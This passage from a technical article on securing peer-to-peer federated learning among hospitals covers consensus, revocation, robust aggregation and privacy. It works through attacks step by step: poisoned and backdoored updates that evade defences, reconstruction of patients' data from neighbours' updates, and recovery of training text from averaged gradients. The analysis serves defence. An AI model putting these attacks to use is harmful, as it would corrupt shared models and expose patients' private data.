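Two versions can't both collect ten echoes. Any two groups of ten among the 12 hospitals share at least eight members, of which at most two are hostile. At least six honest hospitals would have to echo both versions, but an honest hospital echoes only one. If B sends one version to half of the hospitals and another to the rest, neither version collects ten echoes and B's update drops out of the round.

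The cost depends mainly on what the echoes contain. The table assumes 40-megabyte updates and that all 12 hospitals send one in each round.

| Method | Messages per round | Full copies of an update | Traffic per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sending | 132 | 132 | 5.3 GB |
| Signed updates and one exchange of hashes | 264 | 132 | 5.3 GB |
| Reliable broadcast, full updates in the echoes | 3,300 | 1,716 | 68.6 GB |
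| Reliable broadcast, hashes in the echoes | 3,300 | 132 | 5.3 GB |

With hashes, a hospital that received the wrong version has to fetch the right one from a hospital that echoed it. DFL-C instead builds on a scheme that splits each update into coded fragments, from which receivers can reconstruct it.

The hospitals also need to agree on which updates to include, since an update may arrive late or not at all. DFL-C adds a vote on each update and guarantees a common set of at least $N - F$ updates, which is 10 of the 12 here. Every honest hospital then averages the same set and gets the same model.

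Li and colleagues tested DFL-C on networks of four to 13 nodes training image classifiers, and report that reaching agreement took little time compared with local training. This may not hold for larger networks or models with billions of parameters. A poisoned update can pass through the broadcast as easily as an honest one, so DFL-C also weights each agreed update by how close it is to the others and how steady its sender has been.

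### Agreement does not make an update honest

*The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) analyses what signatures can achieve. A commander sends an order to several lieutenants, and the commander or any lieutenant may be a traitor. The loyal lieutenants must all follow the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the order the commander sent.

With unsigned messages, this is possible only if more than two-thirds of the generals are loyal. Unforgeable signatures make it possible with any number of traitors, because a lieutenant can no longer misreport the commander's order. With $m$ traitors, the generals need $m + 1$ rounds of messages, so B and C in the earlier example make a third round necessary. The result assumes that messages arrive within a known time, so that a general can tell when one is missing. DFL-C allows for delays of any length, so it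 needs the two-thirds majority even though its links are authenticated.

If the commander is a traitor, the protocol guarantees only that the loyal lieutenants obey the same order, which may be a disastrous one. Similarly, honest nodes can agree that B sent 120 without knowing whether B's training produced that number.

*Relay Protocol for Approximate Byzantine Consensus* (2020) sets a more demanding goal. Honest nodes must converge while staying within the range of their starting values, even if Byzantine nodes send different values to different nodes. Byzantine nodes can't forge signatures, but signatures can't keep honest nodes within that range, so the protocol also needs a rule for combining values that does.

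A blockchain gives its members a record whose contents and order they agree on. If B has to post a hash of its update there, each neighbour can check that it received the matching version. SwarmShield does this and penalises mismatches. But a blockchain has the same limit, because a node that posts the correct hash of a crafted update passes the check. *SPDL* (2022), a learning system built on a blockchain, also uses a Byzantine-tolerant rule for combining gradients.

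A designer should also check what the ledger records. In Swarm Learning, members send their parameters to an elected leader, who returns the merged model. A hostile leader could return different models to different members, and they could not detect this from a ledger that records only training progress. Posting a hash of the merged model on the ledger would let them detect it, but they would have to repeat the averaging themselves to check the leader's result.

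Public blockchains often use proof of work or stake to limit the influence of Sybils on the ledger, but this doesn't automatically protect the training network. If anyone can post an update for a small fee and every update has equal weight in the average, an attacker can still buy a majority of the updates.

### Revoking a member's credentials

Members need a way to shut out a node once they know it is hostile. GovTech Singapore's *Privacy and Security Controls* advises giving each participant its own certificate and revoking it if the participant leaves or an attacker compromises their machine. It lists malicious updates as a separate risk with its own controls.

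Waiting for a member's certificate to expire is a slow way to remove it, since certificates in FLARE, NVIDIA's federated learning software, last 360 days. Short-lived certificates remove a member only if the issuer stops renewing them. SPIFFE's *Configuring SPIRE* explains that a node joins with a token and SPIRE then renews its identity automatically for as long as it stays connected. Cancelling only the token would therefore leave an existing member in place.

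For the 12 hospitals, revocation could work as follows:

1. Several hospitals sign a notice that names the key and the round from which it is invalid. If the rules require between three and ten signatures, two insiders can neither expel an honest hospital by themselves nor block their own removal. Seven would be a reasonable choice.
2. The hospitals distribute the notice by reliable broadcast, so that they all stop using the key in the same round. Otherwise they would average different sets of updates.
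3. Each hospital removes the key from its member list and closes any open connections that use it. TLS checks certificates when a connection opens, so an existing connection could otherwise continue.
4. Each hospital rejects updates signed with the key for later rounds, including any that other members pass on, and recalculates its mixing weights.

Revocation can't take back the updates that an insider has already read, or remove what it has already added to the model.

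### Stolen keys

A signature proves that someone used a key, but not that its owner did. If a thief uses a hospital's key while the hospital is still training, the two will probably send different updates for the same round, and the check for equivocation will reveal the theft. If the thief can also cut the hospital off from the network, the other participants will receive only the thief's version, so the check will not detect the theft.

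An honest participant can send two signed versions by accident. Its machine might crash after sending an update, restart, train on a fresh random sample and send a different result. To prevent this, each node should save its signed update before sending it and resend the same one after a restart. If two versions conflict, the other hospitals should suspend the key and investigate before accusing anyone of cheating.

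Special hardware makes keys harder to steal. SPIFFE's *SPIRE Server Configuration Reference* includes an option to identify a node through its TPM, a security chip that can hold a private key without letting software copy it. A thief then can't take the key to another machine. Malware on the hospital's own machine can still use the chip to sign crafted updates, so the hospital has to clean or replace the machine before receiving a new certificate.

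### Open or vetted membership

The 12 hospitals should use a vetted list because they already know one another, new members are rare, and a contract can require each hospital to report a stolen key. The list should also record who administers the machines, because an attacker at a supplier that runs nodes for three hospitals would control more than the two in the threat model.

Vetting suits a run over the internet less well, because it slows recruitment and gives someone the power to refuse participants. Werthenbach and Pouwelse argue that such barriers discourage adoption. An open run avoids them, but if new identities are easy to create, an attacker can replace a blocked key and rejoin within seconds. The run therefore needs to require a deposit from newcomers, or give them very little weight until they have done so much useful work that starting again would be a serious setback.

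## Limiting the influence of any one update

Signed updates and a vetted member list make an insider send the same numbers to everyone, but those numbers can still be harmful. To limit the harm, each node can replace plain averaging with robust aggregation. Researchers designed many robust aggregation rules for a federated server, which receives every participant's update. A peer-to-peer node receives only its neighbours' updates, and the only model it can trust is its own. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Federated Learning* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) points out that nodes may also have different numbers of hostile neighbours, and that no node knows how many it has.

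### The main rules on one example

In the earlier state-override example, the victim holds 1.0, two honest neighbours send 1.2 and 0.8, and an insider sends 17, which moves the plain average of the four values to 5.

The *trimmed mean* sorts the $m$ values it has for each parameter, drops the $b$ largest and the $b$ smallest, and averages the rest:

$$x_i^{\text{new}} = \frac{1}{m-2b}\sum_{k=b+1}^{m-b} u_{(k)}$$

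Here $u_{(k)}$ is the $k$-th smallest value. With $b = 1$, the victim drops 0.8 and 17 and moves to 1.1. The *median*, which averages the two middle values when the number of values is even, also gives 1.1. Both rules assume that most of a node's inputs are honest and that honest inputs are similar. They also treat each parameter separately, so they can miss an update whose values are individually ordinary but unusual in combination.

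*Nearest-neighbour averaging* compares whole models. The node measures how far each neighbour's update is from its own, drops the $b$ farthest and averages the others with its own:

$$x_i^{\text{new}} = \frac{1}{m-b}\sum_{j \in \text{kept}} u_j$$

With $b=1$, the victim drops 17 and stays at 1.0. The rule assumes that at most $b$ neighbours are hostile and that honest models are close to the node's own. An insider who knows this can send 1.19, which is closer to the victim's own value than either honest value is. The victim then drops an honest neighbour, and if it drops the 0.8, it moves to 1.13.

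A distance test has no fixed number of places. In Fang and colleagues' rule, BALANCE, node $i$ accepts an update in round $t$ of $T$ only if

$$\|u_i - u_j\| \le c\, e^{-\kappa t/T}\,\|u_i\|.$$

The node averages the accepted updates and then takes the midpoint between that average and its own model. By default $c = 0.3$ and $\kappa = 1$, so the victim at first accepts anything within 0.3 of its own value. It rejects the value 17 and stays at 1.0. The limit shrinks to 0.11 by the end of the run because honest models should grow more alike. It falls below 0.2 about 40% of the way through, so the victim would then start rejecting honest neighbours that still differed from it by 0.2.

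*Self-centred clipping*, which He and colleagues call ClippedGossip, rejects nobody. The node shortens any difference larger than a threshold $\tau$ and averages the results:

$$x_i^{\text{new}} = \sum_j W_{ij}\big(u_i + \text{clip}(u_j - u_i,\ \tau)\big), \qquad \text{clip}(z,\tau) = \min\!\Big(1, \frac{\tau}{\|z\|}\Big)\, z.$$

With $\tau = 0.5$, the differences of 0.2 and −0.2 stay as they are and the difference of 16 becomes 0.5. The victim moves to 1.0 + 0.5/4 = 1.125. This rule assumes that someone has chosen a suitable threshold and that the honest nodes are well enough connected to outweigh the insider.

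| Rule | Victim's value if the insider sends 17 | Highest value the insider can cause in one round |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 5 | No limit |
| Trimmed mean (*b* = 1) or median | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Nearest-neighbour averaging (*b* = 1) | 1.0 | About 1.13 |
| BALANCE, at the start of the run | 1.0 | 1.05 |
| Clipping at 0.5 | 1.125 | 1.125 |

The differences between the robust rules depend on the settings, so the table doesn't show which is best. Fang and colleagues compared several rules on 20 nodes, each with ten neighbours. Four of the nodes were hostile. The nodes learned to recognise handwritten digits from very uneven data. Under the strongest attack, the error rate at the worst-affected honest node rose from 14% to 66% with the median and from 11% to 87% with the trimmed mean. With Krum, which selects a single update, the error stayed at 14% in that attack but reached 90% when the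 attacker poisoned features of the training data. Fang and colleagues report that BALANCE did better than the existing methods, but Gabrielli and Tolomei's tests showed that well-placed attackers can still get a backdoor past it.

### Pushes that add up

Suppose the insider keeps pushing, the victim clips at 0.5, and nobody trains any further. If the honest neighbours stay at 1.2 and 0.8, the victim goes from 1.0 to 1.125, then to 1.19, and settles where the three pulls on it cancel:

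$$(1.2 - x) + (0.8 - x) + 0.5 = 0, \qquad x = 1.25.$$

In practice the honest neighbours would not stay fixed, because they average the victim's model into their own. If the three honest nodes are all neighbours of one another and the insider pushes each of them, their pulls on one another cancel and their mean rises by 0.125 every round. Only the pull of honest training can stop this drift. Without it, the mean goes from 1.0 to 5 in 32 rounds, whereas plain averaging would have put the victim at 5 in one round.

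If two of a victim's three neighbours collude, the victim drifts without limit even if the honest neighbour stays fixed. Each colluder pushes the victim by 0.5, and the victim clips the honest neighbour's pull to at most 0.5, so the victim moves by at least 0.5/4 = 0.125 per round. The median would fail in the first round. If the honest neighbour sent 1.2 and both colluders sent 17, the median would be 9.1.

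### How many hostile neighbours a graph tolerates

Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx (2024), in *Unified Breakdown Analysis for Byzantine Robust Gossip*, worked out the limits for any graph. They write the rules in a common form, in which a node applies a robust sum $F$ to the differences between its own model and its neighbours':

$$x_i^{\text{new}} = u_i - \eta\, F\big(w_{ij},\, u_i - u_j\big)_{j \in \mathcal{N}_i}$$

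Here $w_{ij}$ is the weight of a link and $\eta$ sets the size of the move. ClippedGossip fits this form, as does nearest-neighbour averaging in a full mesh. The limits depend on two numbers:

- $b$ is the largest total weight of links to Byzantine neighbours that any honest node has.
- $\mu_2$ is the *algebraic connectivity* of the honest part of the graph. It is zero if the honest nodes fall into separate groups, and it is larger the harder they are to separate. (Formally, it is the second-smallest eigenvalue of the graph's Laplacian, a matrix with each node's total link weight on the diagonal and minus the weight of each link elsewhere.)

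If $2b \ge \mu_2$, no algorithm can guarantee from $b$ and $\mu_2$ alone that exchanging models brings the honest nodes closer to their true average. Gaucher and colleagues' clipping rule, CS₊, guarantees this whenever $4b < \mu_2$.

In a full mesh where every link has weight 1, $\mu_2$ is the number of honest nodes and $b$ the number of Byzantine ones. The first condition therefore requires fewer than a third of all nodes to be Byzantine, and the second requires fewer than a fifth. With two hostile hospitals out of 12, $4b = 8$ and $\mu_2 = 10$, so the guarantee for CS₊ covers the threat model. With three, $4b = 12$ and $\mu_2 = 9$, so the guarantee no longer holds. For nearest-neighbour averaging, the same analysis requires $8b < \mu_2$, which allows only one hostile hospital, though a better proof might allow more.

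A ring is far worse. If one of 12 nodes is Byzantine, the other 11 form a line with $\mu_2 \approx 0.08$, well below $2b = 2$. Gaucher and colleagues stress that this doesn't mean every algorithm fails on every such graph, and that other measures of a graph might allow more Byzantine nodes in some cases.

A thought experiment by He and colleagues shows why good connections matter. Two large groups of honest nodes, A and B, have a single link between them, and a Byzantine node has one link to each group. Everyone in A holds 0. In one scenario, everyone in B also holds 0, and the Byzantine node pretends to connect A to a third group whose members all hold 1. In the other, everyone in B holds 1 and the imaginary group holds 0. Group A receives the same messages in both scenarios, but the true average is 0 in the first and 0.5 in the second, so A must be wrong by at least 0.25 in one of them.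 The attacker needs only two links to cause this error, however large the groups are.

The guarantee for CS₊ also depends on how it sets the clipping threshold. When all links have weight 1, the threshold is the $2b$-th largest distance between the node's model and its neighbours'. In the four-number example with $b=1$, the distances are 16, 0.2 and 0.2, so the threshold is 0.2 and the victim moves only to 1.05. As honest models become more alike, the threshold and the insider's push both shrink. A fixed threshold can't provide the guarantee, because an insider can keep pushing by 0.5 after the honest differences have almost vanished.

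The theory behind ClippedGossip uses a threshold that a node could calculate only if it knew which neighbours were honest. In practice, He and colleagues set it from the distances to a node's closest neighbours. They found that small changes made little difference, but *Byzantine-Robust Gossip* (2024) describes the threshold as a very sensitive parameter. Gaucher and colleagues later tested several rules against a new attack that pushes the two most weakly connected halves of a network apart. It disrupted ClippedGossip and their version of nearest-neighbour averaging more than older attacks did, while CS₊ held up well.

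### Differences in honest data

Suppose four hospitals send 1, 1, 1 and 5, and one of them is hostile. If the hostile hospital sent the 5, the average of the honest values is 1. If it sent one of the 1s, and the 5 came from a children's hospital with unusual patients, the honest average is 7/3. Any rule for combining the values receives the same four numbers in both cases, so its result will be wrong by at least 2/3 in one of them. A better filter would not help, because the four numbers are not enough to identify the hostile hospital.

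This ambiguity leaves an error that further training does not remove. For ClippedGossip, He and colleagues proved a bound on the squared gradient, which would be zero at a perfect solution. The part of the bound that remains after long training is proportional to

$$\frac{\delta\,\zeta^2}{\lambda^2},$$

where $\delta$ is the largest share of weight that an honest node gives to Byzantine neighbours, $\zeta^2$ measures how much the honest nodes' gradients differ, and $\lambda$ measures how well the honest nodes are connected. It vanishes if there are no attackers or if all honest nodes have the same kind of data.

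A lower bound for training with a server shows that no algorithm can avoid such an error. As Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx (2026) explain in *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness*, with $f$ Byzantine participants out of $n$ there are always cases in which the squared gradient is at least

$$\frac{G^2}{4}\cdot\frac{f}{n-(2+B^2)f}.$$

$G$ measures how much honest gradients differ at the best shared model, and $B$ measures how quickly those differences grow as the model moves away from it. With two attackers out of 12, the bound is $G^2/16$ if $B = 0$ and $G^2/8$ if $B^2 = 2$. At $B^2 = 4$, the bound's denominator reaches zero and no guarantee is possible. Differences in honest data can therefore reduce the tolerable share of attackers from a half to a sixth. A peer-to-peer node has no more information than a server, so it is unlikely to do better.

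Robust rules can also do harm when there is no attacker. In an experiment by He and colleagues, a single link connected two groups of honest nodes, one training on the digits 0 to 4 and the other on 5 to 9. The trimmed mean, the geometric median (the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates) and a filter now called UBAR all got stuck at 50% accuracy. These rules discarded the one update that reached the first group from the second as an outlier, so the first group never learned the other five digits. ClippedGossip did as well as plain averaging because it let part of the unusual update through.

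A second link between the groups helped the other rules, as did *bucketing*, in which a node averages the updates in small random batches before applying its rule. With both changes, every rule exceeded 50%.

### Identifying hostile nodes

*Toward Exact Convergence in Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning*, from April 2026, proposes finding the Byzantine neighbours and cutting them off instead of limiting everyone's influence. The method has three phases:

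1. **Warm-up.** The nodes train with an existing robust rule until their models are similar.
2. **Detection.** Each node divides some unused data into two halves, computes a gradient on each and sends both gradients to its neighbours. Each neighbour compares them with a robust average $\hat g$ of the first gradients it has received.
3. **Optimisation.** Each node stops listening to the neighbours it has identified as Byzantine, and trains normally with the rest.

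In the second phase, node $i$ gives neighbour $j$ the score

$$S_{ij} = \big(g_j^{(1)} - \hat g\big)^{\!\top}\, \Omega\, \big(g_j^{(2)} - \hat g\big),$$

where $\Omega$ only adjusts the scale. An honest node's two gradients miss the average by independent random errors, so the score is about as likely to be negative as positive. Suppose the average is 2.0. An honest neighbour that sends 2.3 and 1.9 scores 0.3 × (−0.1) = −0.03. If a neighbour with poisoned data sends 5.1 and 4.8, both miss in the same direction and it scores 3.1 × 2.8 = 8.68. The negative scores also show how large an honest score can get by chance, and the node uses them to set its cut-off.

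If detection succeeds, no attacker's influence is left in the training. The remaining error then shrinks towards zero, at the same rate as in a network without attackers. The proof assumes that:

- fewer than half of the nodes are Byzantine, and the honest ones stay connected without them
- all honest nodes draw their data from the same distribution
- each Byzantine node draws its data from another distribution, which changes its average gradient enough to stand out from random error.

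The second assumption does not hold for most groups of hospitals. A children's hospital's two gradients would both deviate in the same direction, so the method would mistake the hospital for an attacker. The third assumption fits data poisoning better than crafted updates. An insider who crafts both gradients directly could make them deviate in opposite directions and get a negative score. The insider could also behave honestly until detection ends, since the method tests each neighbour only once.

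The guarantees are also meant for large networks. In one case, the proof limits the number of honest neighbours that a node wrongly cuts off to $2(\log m)^3$, where $m$ is the number of nodes. For 12 hospitals, that limit would be about 31, which is more than the number of hospitals. The method might suit a large run on shared public data, if something else protects the network after the test.

### Attacks on self-centred clipping

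In *Can Decentralized Learning be more robust than Federated Learning?*, Raynal, Pasquini and Troncoso tested ClippedGossip with eight honest nodes and one Byzantine node. The nodes learned to recognise handwritten digits from uneven data. The attacker knew every message and used a repeated form of the state-override attack to steer the honest nodes towards a model with all parameters set to zero.

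On a torus (a grid whose edges wrap around, so each node has four neighbours), accuracy fell from 87.0% to 9.8%, no better than guessing. On a graph of two groups joined by a weak connection, it fell from 80.8% to 9.8%. Clipping only slowed the attacker down, and all the honest models reached the attacker's target within the first 150 of the 300 rounds.

Their other attack, the *sandtrap*, isolates one victim. The attacker sends the victim an update that cancels its neighbours' contributions, so the victim learns only from its own data. Everyone else receives an average of the honest updates, excluding the victim's. On the torus, the victim ended with 9.2% accuracy and the others with 49.4%. This attack relies on equivocation, so neighbours would expose it by comparing signed updates.

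These graphs were very favourable to the attacker. With one node of the nine-node torus hostile, $\mu_2 = 2$ and $b = 1$, so $2b = \mu_2$, the threshold at which no algorithm has a guarantee. The two-group graph is even weaker. The experiment therefore shows that clipping can't make up for a poorly connected graph, but not how well it works when the graph is better connected.

Raynal and Troncoso (2024) later came closer to answering that in *On the Conflict between Robustness and Learning in Collaborative Machine Learning*. They used a full mesh of 20 nodes, two of them hostile, which is well within the limit, and compared three fixed thresholds over 50 rounds. At 0.5, the attacker made little progress, but the honest nodes learned nothing, even without an attack. At 1, both made some progress. At 5, the honest nodes learned quickly, but the attacker had almost complete control by the end.

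They also tried a threshold that each node calculates from the average squared distance to its neighbours. An attacker who first pushed the honest models apart could almost triple it. In the four-number example, a threshold of this kind fails immediately:

$$\tau = \sqrt{\tfrac14\,(0.2^2 + 0.2^2 + 16^2)} \approx 8.0$$

The insider's 17 raises the threshold to 8, so the victim moves to 3.0. The CS₊ threshold depends on the ranking of the distances, not on their average, and with it the victim moves to 1.05. Raynal and Troncoso didn't test CS₊, so their results don't show how well it would have done.

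### The conflict between robustness and learning

Raynal and Troncoso argue that better thresholds can't solve the problem, because restricting a node to updates that resemble its own model protects it from manipulation but also keeps it from learning much from others.

In Fang and colleagues' proof for BALANCE, the bound on the final error includes a term proportional to $c$, the constant that sets how much a neighbour's update may differ from a node's own and still be accepted. The bound is therefore lowest at $c = 0$, when a node ignores its neighbours completely. Ignoring them does no harm in the proof because all nodes are assumed to have the same kind of data, so each could reach the same solution alone. A hospital that joins a consortium to learn about patients it rarely treats needs the other members' updates, because its own data include few such patients.

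Raynal and Troncoso also argue more generally that a node able to tell every good update from every bad one would have no reason to collaborate. It could try out possible updates until it found one it would accept, and so train a good model by itself. They acknowledge that this search would be inefficient, which weakens the argument a good deal, since recognising a good answer is often much easier than finding one. The argument also concerns perfect detection, whereas the designers of clipping rules promise only that the error stays within a bound.

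Rules that judge an update by testing it on the node's own data can miss harm that this data doesn't reveal. A hospital that treats no children, for example, can't tell whether an update improves the diagnosis of children. In an experiment with ten honest nodes, Raynal and Troncoso counted an update as harmful if it did worse on the full dataset than the rule allowed. A node with a tenth of the training data accepted 32% of harmful updates under one such rule and 37% under another. A deliberate attacker could presumably get a larger share of harmful updates accepted.

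A bounded error can still be unacceptable in medicine. Raynal and Troncoso reproduced a published system in which ten participants learn to predict diabetes, and made two of them hostile. Under attack, the models trained with three robust rules learned to predict "no diabetes" for every patient. Their error rate settled at 32% because 68% of the people in the test data didn't have the disease. That matched the best result in the original work, so the error rate alone made the defences look successful.

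### Two clipping limits

Syros and colleagues' defence relies on a node being able to trust its own update more than its neighbours'. They limit the norm of each update $u$, the change in a model since the previous round, by dividing the update by $\max(1, \|u\|/C)$. They could not find a good value for a single limit $C$ applied to all updates, including the node's own. A limit of 0.05 stopped the models from learning, and 0.25 cut the backdoor's success rate from 100% to 40% but badly damaged accuracy. With a limit of 0.5 or 1, the backdoor succeeded almost as often as it did with no defence. Trimming the highest and lowest values did not stop it either.

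They then used a limit of 0.1 for neighbours' updates and 1 for the node's own. After 200 rounds with six of 60 nodes hostile, the backdoor's success rate was 0% and accuracy on ordinary digits was 96%. In a test with uneven data and three hostile nodes, the success rate fell to zero within 100 rounds, although the models learned more slowly. A node with 12 neighbours can still learn from them under these limits, because their updates can total up to 1.2, compared with 1 for the node's own.

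This is a good result against a strong attack, and it shows that useful compromises between robustness and learning are possible. But clipping directly reverses the tenfold amplification that these attackers relied on. The researchers also chose the two limits after trying several values, whereas people setting up a new network would not know in advance which values stop an attack. An insider that keeps its updates within 0.1 and always pushes in the same direction would be a harder test.

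SwarmShield, the trust-score system for Swarm Learning, tracks members' past behaviour, so it could in principle catch such an insider. Its published tests don't show that it does, because the attacks in them did almost no damage even without SwarmShield. A score based on distance from the other members also penalises an honest hospital in every round if its patients are unusual.

### Choosing a rule and a threshold

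The designer starts with the graph, taking $b$ as the largest number of hostile neighbours the threat model allows any honest node, computing $\mu_2$ for the subgraph of honest nodes, and checking whether $4b < \mu_2$. If the inequality fails, the network needs more links, which He and colleagues recommend adding at random. On an unevenly connected graph, the check should cover the worst sets of nodes an attacker could take over.

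The choice of rule depends mostly on the data. If all nodes train on samples from the same public dataset, an update far from the rest is suspicious, and the trimmed mean or a distance test may work well. If the members' data differ, clipping is better because an unusual but honest member keeps some influence. For the 12 hospitals, CS₊ with $b = 2$ would be reasonable. Each hospital measures the distance from its own model to each of the other 11 and clips at the fourth-largest distance. Two insiders can't raise this threshold above the second-largest honest distance just by sending extreme values. They might raise it gradually by driving honest models apart, so the hospitals should also cap the threshold, based on the distances in a trial run without attackers.

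To see whether a maximum is low enough, the designer can estimate how fast insiders could move the network. In a full mesh with equal weights, $b$ insiders among $m$ nodes can shift the honest average by at most $b\tau/m$ per round, which is $\tau/6$ for the hospitals. If a trial shows that a backdoored model is at a distance $D$ from a clean one, the insiders need roughly

$$\frac{mD}{b\,\tau} = \frac{6D}{\tau}$$

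rounds to get there, or 120 rounds if $D = 10$ and $\tau = 0.5$. Honest training may slow them down or happen to help them. If the run lasts 500 rounds, a threshold of 0.5 only delays the attack. Lowering it to 0.1 would stretch the attack to 600 rounds, but the hospitals should then check that each of them still gets a better model than it could train alone, including for the patients it rarely sees.

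## Hiding updates from neighbours while still checking them

Robust rules compare each neighbour's update with the others or with the receiver's own model, so the receiver must be able to read every update. An insider can search the updates it receives for its neighbours' private data. Hiding the updates prevents this but also removes the information the robust rules need.

### What one update reveals

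Membership inference works because a model is usually more confident about examples it has trained on. The attacker runs a record through the model and guesses that it was in the training data if the model's uncertainty falls below a threshold. For a hospital's model, a correct guess could reveal that a particular person was a patient there.

Pasquini and colleagues used this test to compare peer-to-peer and federated training, with image classifiers trained on three standard datasets over a 36-node torus, random graphs and a real social network of 32 people. The two methods learn at different speeds, so they compared models with the same *generalisation error*, the gap between accuracy on training data and on new data. A neighbour's update revealed more than the federated average did, even when this gap was close to zero, because each node's model mostly reflects its own and nearby data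 until the models converge. Giving each node more neighbours reduced the leak. The test is deliberately simple, so the results are better evidence of the difference between the two designs than of how much a skilled attacker could learn.

An insider can improve the test by subtracting other nodes' influence from the victim's update. Suppose it holds 1.0 and receives 1.3 from the victim and 1.0 from each of two other neighbours. If it treats the victim's 1.3 as the average of four equal parts, three of them 1.0, it estimates the victim's own part as 4 × 1.3 − 3 × 1.0 = 2.2. This estimate helped most when the nodes' models had become similar but not identical. When the models were far apart, the unmodified update revealed more.

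Gradient inversion needs the victim's gradient and the parameters the victim started from. In the line A–B–C with equal weights, A held 3 after its local step and received 12 from B, so B knows that A started the next round at 7.5. If A then sends 7.1, B subtracts 7.5 and gets A's local step, −0.4. Dividing by the step size gives the gradient's size, and B can search for training examples that would have produced it.

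As with state override, the insider can do this exactly if it is linked to all of the victim's other neighbours. This is always the case in the hospitals' full mesh. If the insider doesn't know who the victim's neighbours are, it can average different combinations of last round's updates and see which average is closest to the victim's new update. Pasquini and colleagues recovered recognisable pictures from batches of 16 images this way. The recovery worked on batches of 64 when they first used the state-override attack to plant parameters that make gradients more revealing.

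Small updates can still reveal training data. Groups that fine-tune language models often exchange only small adapters, and the attack in *MineGrad* (2026) recovered training text almost perfectly from individual users' adapter gradients. The attacker was a federated server, but a neighbour that isolates a gradient has the same information.

### The echo attack

An active insider can make the victim's next updates reveal more about its data. In Pasquini and colleagues' *echo attack*, the insider isolates the victim's contribution and sends it back in place of its own update, so it needs no data or training of its own. When the victim averages in this update, the victim's data get extra weight and its model starts to memorise them.

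The paper's main text reports that the attack raised generalisation error fourfold. An appendix reports that the victim's error on the 36-node torus was about ten times that of other nodes. The victim remained exposed even after the models had converged, when a passive insider would have lost its advantage.

An insider that echoes every neighbour's update back to its sender has to send different updates to different neighbours, and comparing signed hashes would expose this. It can avoid that check by choosing one victim and sending that victim's update to every neighbour. Self-centred clipping doesn't help, and in Pasquini and colleagues' test it tended to make the attack more effective, because both clipping and the echo weaken other nodes' influence on the victim.

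### Reaching nodes without a direct link

Nodes further away are exposed too. El Mrini, Cyffers and Bellet (2024), in *Privacy Attacks in Decentralized Learning*, treat every message an insider receives as an equation. Suppose the nodes in the line A–B–C average their values of 3, 12 and 6 repeatedly without training. A receives 12 from B in the first round and 7 in the second. A knows that B gives three values equal weight, so

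$$\frac{3 + 12 + c}{3} = 7, \qquad c = 6,$$

and A has recovered C's value without a link to C.

Training makes this harder because each round adds new gradients, which are new unknowns. El Mrini, Cyffers and Bellet assume that each node's gradient stays roughly constant, and look for the gradients that best fit all the messages. On a line of 31 nodes with the attacker at one end, their attack reconstructed informative images from nodes up to 28 steps away with a very simple classifier, and up to 26 steps away with a small neural network.

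The conditions favoured the attacker, who knew the whole graph and its weights. Each node had a single training image, the step size was tiny, and the attack on the simple classifier began near the end of its training. A hospital training on thousands of scans would be a much harder target. The method is also useful for defence. The coefficients in its equations depend only on the graph and its weights, so a designer can estimate before training how much an insider at each position could learn.

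### Secure aggregation with three nodes

Secure aggregation can mask several updates and reveal only their total. Suppose A, B and C are all linked to one another and hold updates of 3, 12 and 6. Each pair agrees on a secret random number, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts from its own. A and B choose 412, A and C choose 305, and B and C choose 770. All sums wrap around at 1,000, so a masked value reveals nothing about the original.

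| Node | Update | Masks | Value sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | + 412 + 305 | 720 |
| B | 12 | − 412 + 770 | 370 |
| C | 6 | − 305 − 770 | 931 |
| Total | 21 | 0 | 2,021, which wraps to 21 |

With TLS alone, A would see B's update of 12, but here it decrypts the message and finds only 370. A knows the mask 412 but not the mask 770, so as far as A can tell, B's update could be any number from 0 to 999. When A adds the three values, the masks cancel and leave 21, which gives an average of 7.

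A can subtract its own update, 3, from the total of 21 to learn that the other two updates add up to 18. If A and C collude, they can also subtract C's 6 and get B's 12, so the masks hide nothing unless at least two members of the group are honest.

If C loses its connection before sending its value, its masks don't cancel and the total is useless. *Privacy-Preserving, Dropout-Resilient Aggregation in Decentralized Learning* (Ghavamipour, Zhao and Turkmen, 2024) addresses this with *secret sharing*, which splits a number into pieces so that a set number of them can restore it but fewer reveal nothing. In a small example, each node hides its update as the starting value of a line with a random slope, then gives every node one point on that line.

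| Hidden update | Line | Piece for A (x = 1) | Piece for B (x = 2) | Piece for C (x = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's 3 | 3 + 5x | 8 | 13 | 18 |
| B's 12 | 12 + 2x | 14 | 16 | 18 |
| C's 6 | 6 + 4x | 10 | 14 | 18 |
| Sum | 21 + 11x | 32 | 43 | 54 |

Each node adds up its pieces and publishes the sum. Any two sums determine the last line, which starts at 21, so the nodes can still find the total if one drops out after handing out its pieces. Real systems use wrap-around arithmetic here too. Ghavamipour and colleagues tested their protocols with up to 1,000 nodes, and with up to 30% of them dropping out. They assume that insiders follow the protocol and that most nodes are honest.

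Nodes can also use *homomorphic encryption*, which lets them add encrypted updates and decrypt only the total. However, if all nodes share one decryption key, an insider can use it to decrypt individual updates. The nodes can split the key among themselves instead, but Ghavamipour and colleagues consider the overhead prohibitive in large systems.

### Subtracting one total from another

If one insider obtains the total for A, B and C (21) and an accomplice obtains the total for A and C (9), they can subtract to find B's update, 12. Pasquini and colleagues point out that this works whichever aggregation protocol the nodes use, because each total is a legitimate result. Stronger masks or trusted hardware would not prevent it.

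A full mesh is also vulnerable if the protocol tolerates dropouts, because the accomplice can pretend the victim has disconnected and ask for a total without it. The hospitals' threat model allows for two colluding insiders, which is enough for this attack. The hospitals should therefore compute only one total per round, over a set of members they have all agreed on. The vote in DFL-C, the system for unreliable networks, produces such a set.

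This solution doesn't suit a sparse graph, where each node needs a total for its own neighbours and the groups overlap. *Topology-Based Reconstruction Prevention for Decentralised Learning* (2023) examined groups of 18 users, including three insiders who followed the protocol and had no control over the graph. The insiders reconstructed a user's private data 11.0% of the time, after an average of 8.8 sums each. The study concerned repeated sums of private data rather than training, where updates change every round.

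### Recovering text from a total

Even a single total can reveal training data. In November 2026, Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues, in *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning*, showed that one participant could recover other participants' sentences word for word from an average. They studied training with a server, where each participant sees only the average, just as nodes do under secure aggregation. The attack has five steps:

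1. The attacker subtracts its own contribution from the average.
2. It finds out which words the others trained on. In many language models, the gradient has non-zero entries in the input word table only for those words.
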